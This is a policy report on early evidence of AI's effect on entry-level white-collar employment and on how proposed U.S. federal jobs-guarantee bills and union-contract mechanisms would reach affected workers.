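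The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand a task over or work through it with the model's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell for young workers in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where people mostly use AI as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why high interest rates would hurt only the first group of occupations.

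The researchers suggest that AI is good at what people can learn from a textbook and worse at what they learn on the job. A new bookkeeper has mostly textbook knowledge, while one with 20 years' experience also knows which client tends to forget invoices.

A 19 percent gap could be real and still not show up in the national unemployment rate, because it affects a small share of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of them started out in the exposed occupations. If their employment in those occupations had kept pace, the sample would have only about 1 percent more jobs.

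### Studies that find little

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for AI's effect on jobs among new graduates, where most people expected it. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, since graduates' unemployment is usually high in those months. The rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to new graduates' unemployment, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

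This result and the payroll study's can both be true. The household survey counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a restaurant as employed, while the payroll data show one fewer young analyst. The household survey also includes too few recent graduates to detect a small change.

The payroll study's gap mostly disappears in a larger government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed ones in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so the gap may be wider at big companies. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), a summary of the work, traces the disagreement mainly to education, health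 care and public administration, and attributes part of it to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The comparison also ends in 2024, before much of the widening. Still, the 19 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the asset manager Apollo, found an effect on pay but none on employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell 6.7 percent in those where people use Claude most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in base pay. Oddly, the Apollo study found the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among the highest earners. Low-wage workers got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff in 2021 and 2022, and the end of those raises could explain some of the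 slowdown.

Yale University's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). If the harm is limited to beginners, studies that cover workers of all ages will tend to find no clear link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss either.

### Separating AI from everything else

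ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to measure because firms already had other reasons to hire less when it was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates eight months earlier, which made expanding more expensive. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A change in tax law in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

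The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline in office jobs. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, which was only five months after ChatGPT's release. The best AI systems of 2023 solved 4.4 percent of the problems on a standard software engineering test, compared with 71.7 percent a year later. Few firms could have replaced many people with the earlier systems. Finance, information and professional services normally add jobs outside recessions. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these industries had cut more jobs than they added for three years, starting long before AI threatened jobs more widely.

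Researchers try to get around this by comparing workers who should have felt the same shocks but differ in their exposure to AI. If interest rates were to blame, the gap should shrink after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them. The table shows the results of several such adjustments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Each figure compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

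| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Very unlikely |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Very unlikely |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Very unlikely |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | Unlikely |
| All three | 8.0 | Quite possibly |

Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference, which is evidence against either the tax change or the technology hiring boom being the main cause.

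Adjusting for education matters much more and cuts the gap in half. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. But if school closures in the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, education is a rival explanation and the smaller figure is closer to the truth. The effect of AI on these workers probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, though it could be smaller than both if other factors also contribute to the gap.

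Remote work is another possible explanation, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job ads and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data and still found a link with AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work, so the question is still open.

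A return to normal after the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. Young workers in AI-exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and lost that gain by November 2022. They then lost another 17 or 18 points.

Trade policy is a weaker explanation for this pattern. Tariffs should hurt manufacturers first, yet manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, helped by heavy investment in AI. Uncertainty about tariffs could still make any firm delay hiring. To account for such shocks, the payroll researchers also compared jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones at the same firm. The results point in the same direction but vary more with the choice of sample.

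Employers' explanations for layoffs don't settle how much AI has affected jobs. A chief executive who cuts staff after a bad year, or after hiring too many people in 2021, may blame AI because investors would rather hear about efficiency than a mistake. Others may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. At a layoff rate of 1 percent, more than 1.5 million people lose their jobs in an ordinary month, so even a large announcement is a small part of the total. Announcements also leave out reduced hiring, which seems to be most of the problem.

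Recent data on job openings are just as ambiguous. The rate of openings reached 4.6 percent in October, the highest since May 2024, but the hiring rate did not rise. Irwin notes that finance and professional services, which seem vulnerable to AI, accounted for much of the increase in openings. That could be the start of a recovery, but AI also makes it easy to write and post job ads, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to advertise jobs they are less serious about filling.

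### Forecasts of much larger losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) recount in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an earlier version of the payroll study. The forecast could still come true by 2030, but losses so far are well behind it and would have to speed up. The payroll gap grew by about four points in the year to June 2026. At that rate it would reach only about 36 percent by May 2030, even if AI caused all of it and the ADP sample were typical.

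Job losses might still grow. The payroll data end in June 2026, AI systems keep getting better, and firms usually need time to reorganize around a new technology. In September 2026 Anthropic set out three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gives a horizon of four years for the loss in its title. By the Burning Glass Institute's count of office jobs, one in five would be more than 6 million, about four times the current shortfall. The scenarios are not predictions, and they come from a company whose value depends on how much work its models can do.

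Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could have "the highest unemployment rate among them in years—even without a recession." Fairlie and Wu quote the warning, but their summer figures show no such spike. Bill Gates's milder worry, that young people would find fewer entry-level openings, has proved more accurate.

McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. It suggests that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Even so, millions of people could be unable to get those jobs, because only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential.

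Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argues that AI may take over many tasks without taking over the jobs that contain them. A paralegal who no longer summarizes documents still has to call witnesses and meet filing deadlines. If legal work gets cheaper, clients may also buy more of it, and the firm may need as many paralegals as before. About half of American workers now use AI, and job loss has not been widespread, which supports this view. The argument is less reassuring for beginners, because employers often hire them for the tasks AI does best, so a firm could keep all its experienced paralegals and still stop hiring new ones.

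### Whom a jobs program would have to reach

A program for people who lose their jobs to AI would miss most of the harm that researchers have found. A 23-year-old who applied for 200 office jobs and got none has no layoff notice. State unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so someone who has never held a steady job usually gets nothing. Regular benefits last at most 26 weeks in most states, so many of the 1.9 million long-term unemployed have probably used theirs up. If the program found participants through layoff notices or benefit records, it would reach few of these people.

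Applicants could not prove that AI was responsible, either. Economists with millions of payroll records can't tell how much of the gap AI caused, and a caseworker could not tell whether AI was the reason one person's applications were rejected. A program open to anyone out of work would avoid this problem, but most participants would be out of work for reasons that have little to do with AI. Such a program could still be worthwhile, but AI's effect on jobs would be a poor guide to how many places it needed.

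Many of those affected have jobs they didn't train for, so they don't count as unemployed. They would join the program only if it offered something better than their current work. Most are young and were aiming for office work, so the construction and care jobs common in such programs may not suit them.

The program's size is harder still to judge. With unemployment at 4 percent, a program sized for Amodei's forecast would struggle to fill its places, while one sized for today's shortfall would be too small if the forecast came true. Congress would need to let the program grow quickly and tie that growth to something other than the national unemployment rate, which fell while young people's prospects in office work got worse.

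## How a national jobs program would work

The Working Families Party has not designed its national jobs program, but members of Congress introduced three measures in the second half of 2026 that show how one might work. Representative Greg Casar proposed grants for public-service jobs in August, and Representative Ayanna Pressley called for a legal right to a public job in September. Both had signed the Guarantee. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was not on the May list of endorsers, introduced a bill in September to fund temporary jobs for people who have been out of work for a long time. The three measures differ so much that someone who could start work at once under one might never qualify under another.

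### The choices in any jobs program

Eligibility and pay largely determine how big a jobs program gets. If it is open to every adult and pays $25 an hour, a cashier who earns $16 has a good reason to apply, and the program could attract more people who have jobs than people who don't. If it pays the minimum wage, few cashiers will switch, but it won't help a laid-off office worker with a mortgage much either. Congress could keep a well-paid program small by admitting only people who have been out of work for, say, six months. But then people who lose their jobs have to wait six months to get in, and taking a few weeks of restaurant work might restart the wait.

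Congress also has to decide what triggers the program. A program that is always open responds fastest, because people can apply when they lose work. A program that expands when unemployment passes a certain level depends on choosing the right statistic, and the national unemployment rate would have been a poor choice in 2026. If Congress has to vote on funding in each downturn, help will probably come late.

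The work has to suit the length of the jobs. A crew can clear vacant lots when many people are unemployed and stop when its members find other jobs. A childcare center has to stay open after the economy recovers, so it needs permanent staff or a steady supply of new workers. Permanent jobs solve that problem, but they may also keep people in the program when private firms are hiring again. Short placements leave little time for training, since a one-year job doesn't justify spending a year teaching someone a trade.

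A federal agency could hire everyone in the program itself, but mayors and local nonprofits know better whether their town needs library assistants or flood repairs. They also have budgets to balance, though, so a city that already planned to hire ten park workers might pay them with federal money and spend its own on something else. Those ten jobs would count as new under the program, even though the city would have no more workers than it had planned. This is a form of *substitution*, in which people in publicly funded jobs replace regular workers, so that total employment rises by less than the number of people placed.

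### Pressley's right to a public job

Rep. Ayanna Pressley would open the program to nearly everyone. Her press release of 17 September, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), describes an "enforceable legal right to a quality job", funded federally and administered locally. A right is enforceable if people can appeal or sue when the government fails to honor it. Without that recourse, a local office with no openings could leave applicants on a waiting list, as often happens with federal housing vouchers.

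The measure is a "sense of the House" resolution, which states an opinion, so adopting it would not by itself give anyone a legal right to a job. Pressley first introduced it in 2021. The terms described here come mainly from the previous version, U.S. Congress' *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government to create a Federal job* (2024), and Pressley may have changed some of them in 2026.

The program would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The 2024 version had the same minimum, which is now worth a little less because of inflation. At 40 hours a week, a worker earning the minimum would make $52,000 a year. Workers would also get health insurance like that of federal employees, retirement benefits, paid vacation, and paid sick and family leave.

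Someone who wanted a job would go to a local employment office. The office would look for a match in a "community job bank", a list of projects that residents and local governments had put together. The Labor Department would run the program, and the Treasury would release the money. People could work full-time or part-time, for a short or long period depending on their needs, and 16- and 17-year-olds could work part-time. For the first three years, the money would go to the areas with the greatest need for jobs. That is a sensible way to start a large program, but an unemployed person in a prosperous suburb might have to wait, which conflicts with the idea that everyone has a right to a job.

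The projects are supposed to create new jobs without displacing public-sector workers. Private employers have no similar protection and would have to compete with the program for workers. Pressley's release presents this as an advantage, because low-wage firms would have to improve pay and benefits. A restaurant that pays $15 an hour would have to move closer to $25, offer something else that workers value, or lose staff.

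AI plays little part in Pressley's argument. The release presents the job guarantee as an unmet demand of the civil rights movement and a remedy for Black unemployment. It also calls national unemployment "surging", although the rate was half a percentage point lower in November 2026 than a year earlier. But Pressley's point that the program would be an "automatic stabilizer" applies well to AI job losses. Spending would rise as people lost work and applied, then fall as they found other jobs. Congress wouldn't have to forecast how many jobs AI would eliminate, and applicants wouldn't have to prove that AI was to blame.

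### Casar's grants for public-service jobs

Casar's bill would give money to employers and let them choose whom to hire. It would also create a Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department, with the same initials, WPA, as the Works Progress Administration, the best-known jobs agency of the 1930s. The official record of the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), dates it to 6 August, a day before Casar announced it. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it with Casar, and Ro Khanna, another endorser, joined two weeks later.

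The new agency would award grants competitively. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions could receive them. Recipients would hire people to build housing, modernize infrastructure, or care for children and older people. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation, lists 17 fields of work in all, including health, education, conservation and local news. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage comparable to a federal employee's, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The agency would give priority to permanent, full-time jobs.

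Nobody would have a right to one of these jobs. A city could advertise for ten childcare workers and pick the ten best applicants, some of whom might already have jobs. PolicyRisk mentions no requirement that new hires be unemployed or have lost a job to AI. Casar presents the program as a way to "offset AI layoffs", and it might do so in total numbers, but the people it hired could be quite different from those who had lost jobs to AI.

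Pay would only have to meet the minimum wage that applies to the job. In Texas, Casar's home state, that is the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, or $11,310 a year for 30 hours a week. Employers would usually have to offer more to hire anyone, and good health coverage is worth a lot to someone without it, but workers would not be guaranteed anything close to Pressley's $25 an hour.

The program would start even without mass unemployment. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), a tax on AI companies would pay for it, at rates that start low and rise with unemployment. The lowest rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less. The bill uses U-4, a rate slightly broader than the usual one because it includes people who have stopped looking for work in the belief that there are no jobs for them. By that measure, unemployment was about 4.2 percent in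 November 2026, so well over a million more people would have to be out of work before the tax rates went up.

Like the usual unemployment rate, U-4 does not count graduates who settle for restaurant work as unemployed. But the tax would also raise more money if AI companies sold more, even at the lowest tax rates. The program could therefore grow while firms used AI to avoid hiring beginners, although its growth would not be tied to the number of beginners affected.

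The bill also has an unusual rule that a human must perform the main duties of each job. Presumably, a city couldn't use a grant to hire someone to answer phones if a chatbot would take the calls.

### Van Hollen's temporary jobs

Van Hollen announced the Ready to Work Act on 30 September. The press release, carried by Targeted News Service, cites concern about AI and nearly two million long-term unemployed people. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes a plan to create paid jobs for this group. The article's tags include Jeff Merkley, who signed the Guarantee, and Senators Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal. They are probably cosponsors, though the tags don't prove it.

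Van Hollen's figure closely matches the official count of people out of work for at least 27 weeks, so the bill may use that cutoff. That would exclude about 72 percent of people unemployed in November. Many of them will find work without help, which is the main argument for making people wait. The pay, the employers and the length of the temporary jobs are less clear.

A temporary job is most useful if it leads to a permanent one. Sen. Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Wyden Introduce the Long-Term Unemployment Elimination Act* describes an earlier bill with that aim, meant to give people "the skills and experience they need to stay employed." Employers often avoid applicants with long gaps in their work history, so a recent job would help. It would help less if AI now does the kind of work the person is looking for, because they could do well in a one-year placement and still face the same shortage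 of openings.

Congress could also limit a program by place. In February 2026, two months before the party launched the Guarantee, Senator Cory Booker introduced the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill for a pilot program, with Merkley and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Labor to establish a pilot*, the three-year pilot would be open only to areas with unemployment at least one and a half times the national rate. Local governments and tribes would compete for grants, and the winners would have to offer a job to every adult resident who applied.

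In November, that would have meant unemployment of 6 percent or more. AI is unlikely to push many areas that high if it mainly slows hiring for office jobs, so the pilot would probably go to places that were struggling before ChatGPT was released. The pilot would therefore do little about AI job loss, but it would help Congress learn how many people take up a guaranteed job before offering one nationwide.

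### Two applicants

Suppose a 24-year-old finished college at the start of June 2026 and has applied for office jobs since then without getting an offer. Suppose also that a 50-year-old processed insurance claims for $30 an hour until the employer cut the job at the end of August. The table shows what would happen to them if each measure had already been in force. It assumes that Congress had turned Pressley's resolution into law and that the cutoff in Van Hollen's bill was 27 weeks.

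| Measure | When the graduate qualifies | When the claims processor qualifies | Possible work | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressley's resolution | June 2026 | End of August 2026 | Library or school assistant; disaster relief | $25 an hour |
| Casar's bill | When a local employer with a grant picks them | The same | Child care; housing; local news | The applicable minimum wage ($7.25 an hour in Texas) |
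| Van Hollen's bill | Early December 2026, if a first job search counts | Early March 2027 | A temporary job, type unclear | Unclear |

Pressley's version would help the graduate most, who would go from no income to $52,000 a year. The local office might suggest that the graduate work in a library or a school. The processor has spent years checking forms against rules. That experience would be useful in an office that handles disaster relief applications, and disaster recovery is one of the fields Pressley lists. But the job would pay the processor $10,400 a year less than full-time work at $30 an hour.

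The processor might prefer to collect unemployment insurance while looking for a job at the old wage. The resolution leaves those benefits in place, but states generally stop paying people who turn down suitable work. Congress would have to decide whether a guaranteed job counts as suitable. If it does count, the processor could lose the benefits by refusing one.

Under Casar's bill, both would have to compete for whatever jobs local employers had created. A childcare center would probably prefer someone who had worked with children. The processor might do better at a housing agency that needs someone to review applications, and the graduate at a local news outlet. If no employer in the area had won a grant, neither would get anything.

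Van Hollen's bill would suit the processor fairly well, because in most states the job offer would come at about the time regular unemployment benefits ran out. The graduate's position is less certain. The official statistics count a first job search as unemployment, but a program that relied on benefit records would miss the graduate. A month of restaurant work in September could also restart the 27 weeks, in which case the graduate would have qualified sooner by turning that work down.

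### Office workers in care and construction jobs

Much of the work in these measures is in care, construction or repair, while the jobs most exposed to AI are in offices. A program could create enough jobs and still offer people work they couldn't do or wouldn't want. There is little direct evidence on how often this would happen to office workers, but McKinsey estimates that few workers could move into growing jobs without much retraining, which suggests the problem is serious.

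Some jobs require more training than a short program could provide. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for a nursing assistant, or about two weeks full-time, while an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. The House version of Booker's pilot would allow up to eight weeks of paid training, according to PolicyRisk, which is ample for a nursing assistant but far too short for an electrician. Casar would let up to a fifth of the program's money go to existing federal training schemes. Pressley goes furthest, with paid apprenticeships and no fixed limit on how long people can stay in the program, so a participant could in principle complete an apprenticeship.

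A 50-year-old claims processor has fewer working years left to benefit from a long apprenticeship and may not be able to carry drywall all day. Care work is also physically demanding, and it requires patience that a training course can't easily teach. Some claims processors would be very good with small children, but others would be unhappy in the job, and the children in their care would be unhappy too.

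Supporters can reply that nobody would have to take a particular job. The 2024 U.S. Congress text promises workers "meaningful choice" and lists work well beyond care and construction, including libraries, scientific research and the documentation of American history. Pressley also argues in it that training alone has never produced full employment. That is a fair objection to offering the processor only a course, which might not lead to a job.

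The programs would also need office staff, such as payroll clerks and caseworkers. If one job in 20 in a program of 2 million were administrative, that would be 100,000 office jobs. This would help, but it is small next to the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute considers missing. AI could probably do much of this office work. Under Casar's rule on human duties, the government would then be paying people to do work that private firms have automated. Some voters would see that as the point of the program and others as a waste of money.

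Location is a smaller problem for care jobs than for construction jobs. Every county has children and old people, and the number of older Americans is growing, but a housing project may be 60 miles from the people who need the work. Local job banks would help, and Pressley would also provide help with transportation and child care. Competitive grants could make the problem worse, because the cities best at writing applications aren't always the ones where people have lost jobs.

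Pay is a harder problem. Child care usually pays well under $20 an hour, and few people who earned $30 in an office would switch for that. If the program paid $25, many would at least consider it, but so would nearly everyone who already works in a private childcare center. Elyse Shaw of the Center for Law and Social Policy, an advocacy group that supports Pressley's resolution, would probably welcome this. In Pressley's release, Shaw says care work is undervalued and often doesn't pay a living wage.

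A job guarantee would have jobs for both the childcare worker and the claims processor, and private childcare centers would have to raise wages, and probably their fees, to keep their staff. If the program instead offered a fixed number of well-paid jobs, employers would have good reason to choose experienced childcare workers first, and the claims processor could then apply for the jobs those workers had left, at the old pay.

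## What it takes to make the jobs union jobs

A job that Congress pays for becomes a union job only when a union and the employer sign a contract that covers it, which usually takes more than a year in a new workplace. The Guarantee's jobs program could avoid the delay by placing people where a contract already exists. But few private employers have one, and since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to end most union contracts in the federal government.

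### Where the union jobs are

Unions represented 11.2 percent of employees in 2025, or 16.5 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That includes 1.8 million people who work under a union contract but have not joined the union. The industries in the table are private-sector only.

| Group | Share of employees a union represents |
|---|---|
| All private-sector employees | 6.8% |
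| Construction | 12.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | 8.0% |
| Insurance | 1.8% |
| All public-sector employees | 36.4% |
| Federal government | 31.1% |
| State government | 32.7% |
| Local government | 41.4% |

A program run mainly through local governments would produce far more union jobs than one run through private employers. Union membership among private-sector workers fell from 16.5 percent in 1983 to 5.9 percent in 2025, according to *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* by CEPR, a left-leaning think tank.

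The federal figure is probably too high. It comes from a household survey that counts every union member as represented, even one whose agency has canceled its contract. The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* notes that federal representation rose from 29.9 to 31.1 percent, the largest one-year increase since 2011, although the administration spent most of that year trying to end federal bargaining. Some workers may have joined a union in response, which would raise the figure without giving them a contract. *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers*, in the union activist magazine Labor Notes, also warns that the count doesn't yet reflect the full effect of these efforts on public workers.

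A union job usually pays more, but the difference depends on the field. In construction, the median full-time union member earns $1,585 a week, 40 percent more than the median nonunion worker. In healthcare support jobs, such as nursing assistant, the median member earns $884, only 14 percent more. That is about $22 an hour for a 40-hour week, less than the $25 that Representative Ayanna Pressley wants to guarantee, so a union job in care work may still be low-paid. These comparisons don't adjust for experience or location.

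### How a job gets a union contract

Workers at a private childcare center would usually start by signing cards that say they want a union. Once 30 percent have signed, they can ask the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees private-sector organizing, to hold an election. The union needs a majority of the votes cast to win. The employer can also recognize the union without an election if the union shows it has majority support.

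A union that wins recognition still has to negotiate a contract. The employer has to bargain in good faith but doesn't have to agree to anything, and some workplaces never get a first contract. This is a serious problem for a program of temporary jobs, because someone with a 12-month placement could vote for a union in the third month and be gone before the contract took effect. The board also often excludes people hired for a fixed term from the group that a union represents.

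Congress could shorten the wait for a first union contract by passing the Faster Labor Contracts Act, a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. The bill would set deadlines for reaching a first contract and send stalled talks to arbitration. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) describes growing support for it in both parties.

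Petitioning for a union election has become riskier for some workers. The Senate has confirmed a third Republican to the labor board, which is now likely to reconsider Biden-era rulings that favored unions, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* describes student workers who withdrew their petition because the board might have used it to overturn a 2016 decision that gave student workers at private universities the right to bargain. People in a jobs program could face a similar dispute if an employer argued that they were trainees, not employees.

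### Six tools for a jobs program

The simplest approach is to fill vacancies at employers that already have a union contract. If a unionized hospital needs a nursing assistant, the program can train and refer someone, and the existing contract will cover the job. Gupta (2024) describes a campaign in Los Angeles that won a health care careers program. Its backers planned the program with unions and community colleges. The program used federal training money and was still running more than 20 years later.

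But the hospital would have hired somebody anyway, so the program changes who gets the job without adding one. Union vacancies are also limited. Unions represent about 8.4 million private-sector workers. If their employers hired at the economy-wide rate of 3.4 percent a month, they would fill about 290,000 of these jobs a month. The actual number is probably lower because union workers quit less often.

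Construction workers move from one contractor to another, so many of their unions run a hiring hall. The hall keeps a list of available workers and sends them out when a contractor calls. Beginners start as apprentices, working under a contract for a rising share of the full wage while they learn the trade. An apprentice with a unionized contractor has a union job from the first day. But if the program sent 1,000 beginners to a hall with work for 200, the other 800 would be on a waiting list.

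A *project labor agreement* sets the terms of work on a construction project before anyone is hired. The owner, such as a city building apartments, requires every contractor to follow one agreement with the building unions that covers pay, benefits and usually hiring through the union hall. Nonunion firms can still bid if they accept the terms. The White House's *Progress by Biden-Harris Good Jobs Task Force* (2024) counted more than 600 projects with agreements in place or in negotiation. These agreements are probably the best tool for a program that builds housing, although the union jobs end with the project. They wouldn't work for child care, because federal law allows agreements made before hiring only in construction.

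Prevailing-wage rules are weaker. Contractors on federally funded construction must pay workers in each trade at least the local going rate, as set by the Labor Department. Where most electricians belong to a union, that is usually the union rate. But a nonunion contractor can pay it and remain nonunion, and its electricians would have no union to defend them against unfair dismissal.

Congress could also attach a neutrality condition to its grants. An employer that took the money would promise not to campaign against a union, and might agree to recognize one without an election. The condition would make union jobs more likely, but workers would still have to organize and then negotiate a contract.

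Finally, a government can hire people directly into positions that an existing union contract covers. If a city's contract covers its 50 library assistants, hiring ten more would normally add ten union jobs. But if a federal agency employed the ten and lent them to the city, the city's contract might not apply to them.

| Tool | What the worker gets | Does it create a job? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling vacancies at unionized employers | A union job at once | No |
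| Hiring hall or apprenticeship | A union job when there is work | No |
| Project labor agreement | A union job until the project ends | Only if the program pays for the project |
| Prevailing-wage rule | Union-level pay in some places | Only if the program pays for the project |
| Neutrality condition | A better chance of a union job later | Only if the grant pays for new jobs |
| Direct public employment | A union job at once, if a contract covers the position | Yes, apart from any substitution |

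Under Representative Greg Casar's bill, whether the jobs were union jobs would depend on which employers won the grants. A childcare worker employed by a city might have a union contract immediately, while one at a nonprofit might never get one.

### What states can and can't do

Federal labor law prevents states from writing most of their own rules for private-sector unions. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that stopped employers from using state grants to campaign for or against a union. But in 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency require a project labor agreement for the cleanup of Boston Harbor, because the agency was buying construction, not regulating employers. A state jobs program could require such an agreement on its own building sites but would have trouble requiring every nonprofit it funded to stay neutral in union campaigns. Congress can make exceptions to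 federal labor law, so a federal program would have more freedom.

Free speech is a separate limit on what the government can require of employers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court kept California from enforcing a law that protects workers who skip meetings about their employer's political or religious views. Bruenig (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*, explains that the court relied on the First Amendment and did not decide whether federal labor law also blocks the California law. An employer could make a similar argument against a grant's neutrality condition, but a condition is easier to defend than a ban because the employer can turn down the grant.

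California also passed a law to let its state labor board take over when the federal board can't act. The federal board is asking a court to block that law permanently, according to Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*.

States have more freedom to set union rules for workers whom federal labor law doesn't cover. In spring 2026, 70,000 Massachusetts rideshare drivers won a union under a state system. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) presents this as a model for other states. A jobs program could use a similar approach for home care. Several states already treat home care aides as public employees for collective bargaining, even though the aides work in private homes.

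About half the states ban contracts that require every worker to pay the union, and since 2018 no government employee has had to pay. Thousands of government workers in Illinois have left their unions, according to *Illinois at near record-low union membership in 2025* by Illinois Policy, a group that favors smaller government. These rules weaken unions financially, but a union contract can still cover a job when the worker pays nothing.

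Bans on public-sector bargaining are a bigger obstacle. North Carolina forbids state and local governments from signing union contracts, and Texas does the same, with exceptions mainly for police and firefighters. If Austin, part of which is in Casar's district, used one of his grants to hire childcare workers, they could not have a union contract under current state law. Congress could send the money to Texas nonprofits instead, or refuse to fund governments that don't bargain, but refusing would leave out many of the people the program is for.

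### The fight over federal workers' contracts

A federal agency could employ participants itself, but it is now uncertain whether they could bargain collectively. In March 2025 President Trump banned collective bargaining at most agencies on national security grounds. Several agencies have since canceled their contracts, and unions have sued. *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense* (Wagner, 2026) describes one attempt, from July 2026, to restore bargaining through the courts.

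A court victory can settle little, as a dispute at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows. In August a judge ordered the department to keep its contracts with the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union. *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA's contested union contract expiration* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in October an appeals panel found the order went too far in addressing whether the department was complying with particular parts of the contract. By late November the judge had found that managers were trying to "subvert" earlier rulings but had declined to change the order.

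Prison staff are in a similar position. The Bureau of Prisons is appealing rulings that blocked it from ending union contracts, and the government is trying to have those rulings put on hold during the appeal (*Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*, Wagner, 2026). Unions can't easily take these disputes to the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), the agency that normally hears them. The National Treasury Employees Union says a September decision by the FLRA proves that the union has to go to court (*FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs*, Wagner, 2026).

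Congress could restore bargaining rights by law. *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump's anti-union EO* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in 2025 the House passed a defense bill that would have halted the ban, but that the Senate removed that provision. A law creating a federal jobs program would need its own guarantee of bargaining rights. Even then, most of the program's workers probably couldn't negotiate their wages, because Congress and the president set pay for most federal employees.

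### What unions want on AI

The Working Families Party's list of endorsers includes no unions, and no national union seems to have commented publicly on the Guarantee. This doesn't mean unions oppose it, since they helped found the party and have little reason to object to more union jobs. But their own AI campaigns are mostly about giving workers a say in how employers use the technology.

A week after the party's launch, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, promised to make limits on AI a major issue in the midterms (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). The principles in the federation's Workers First Initiative on AI include training, transparency and human oversight. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, led a letter supporting them.

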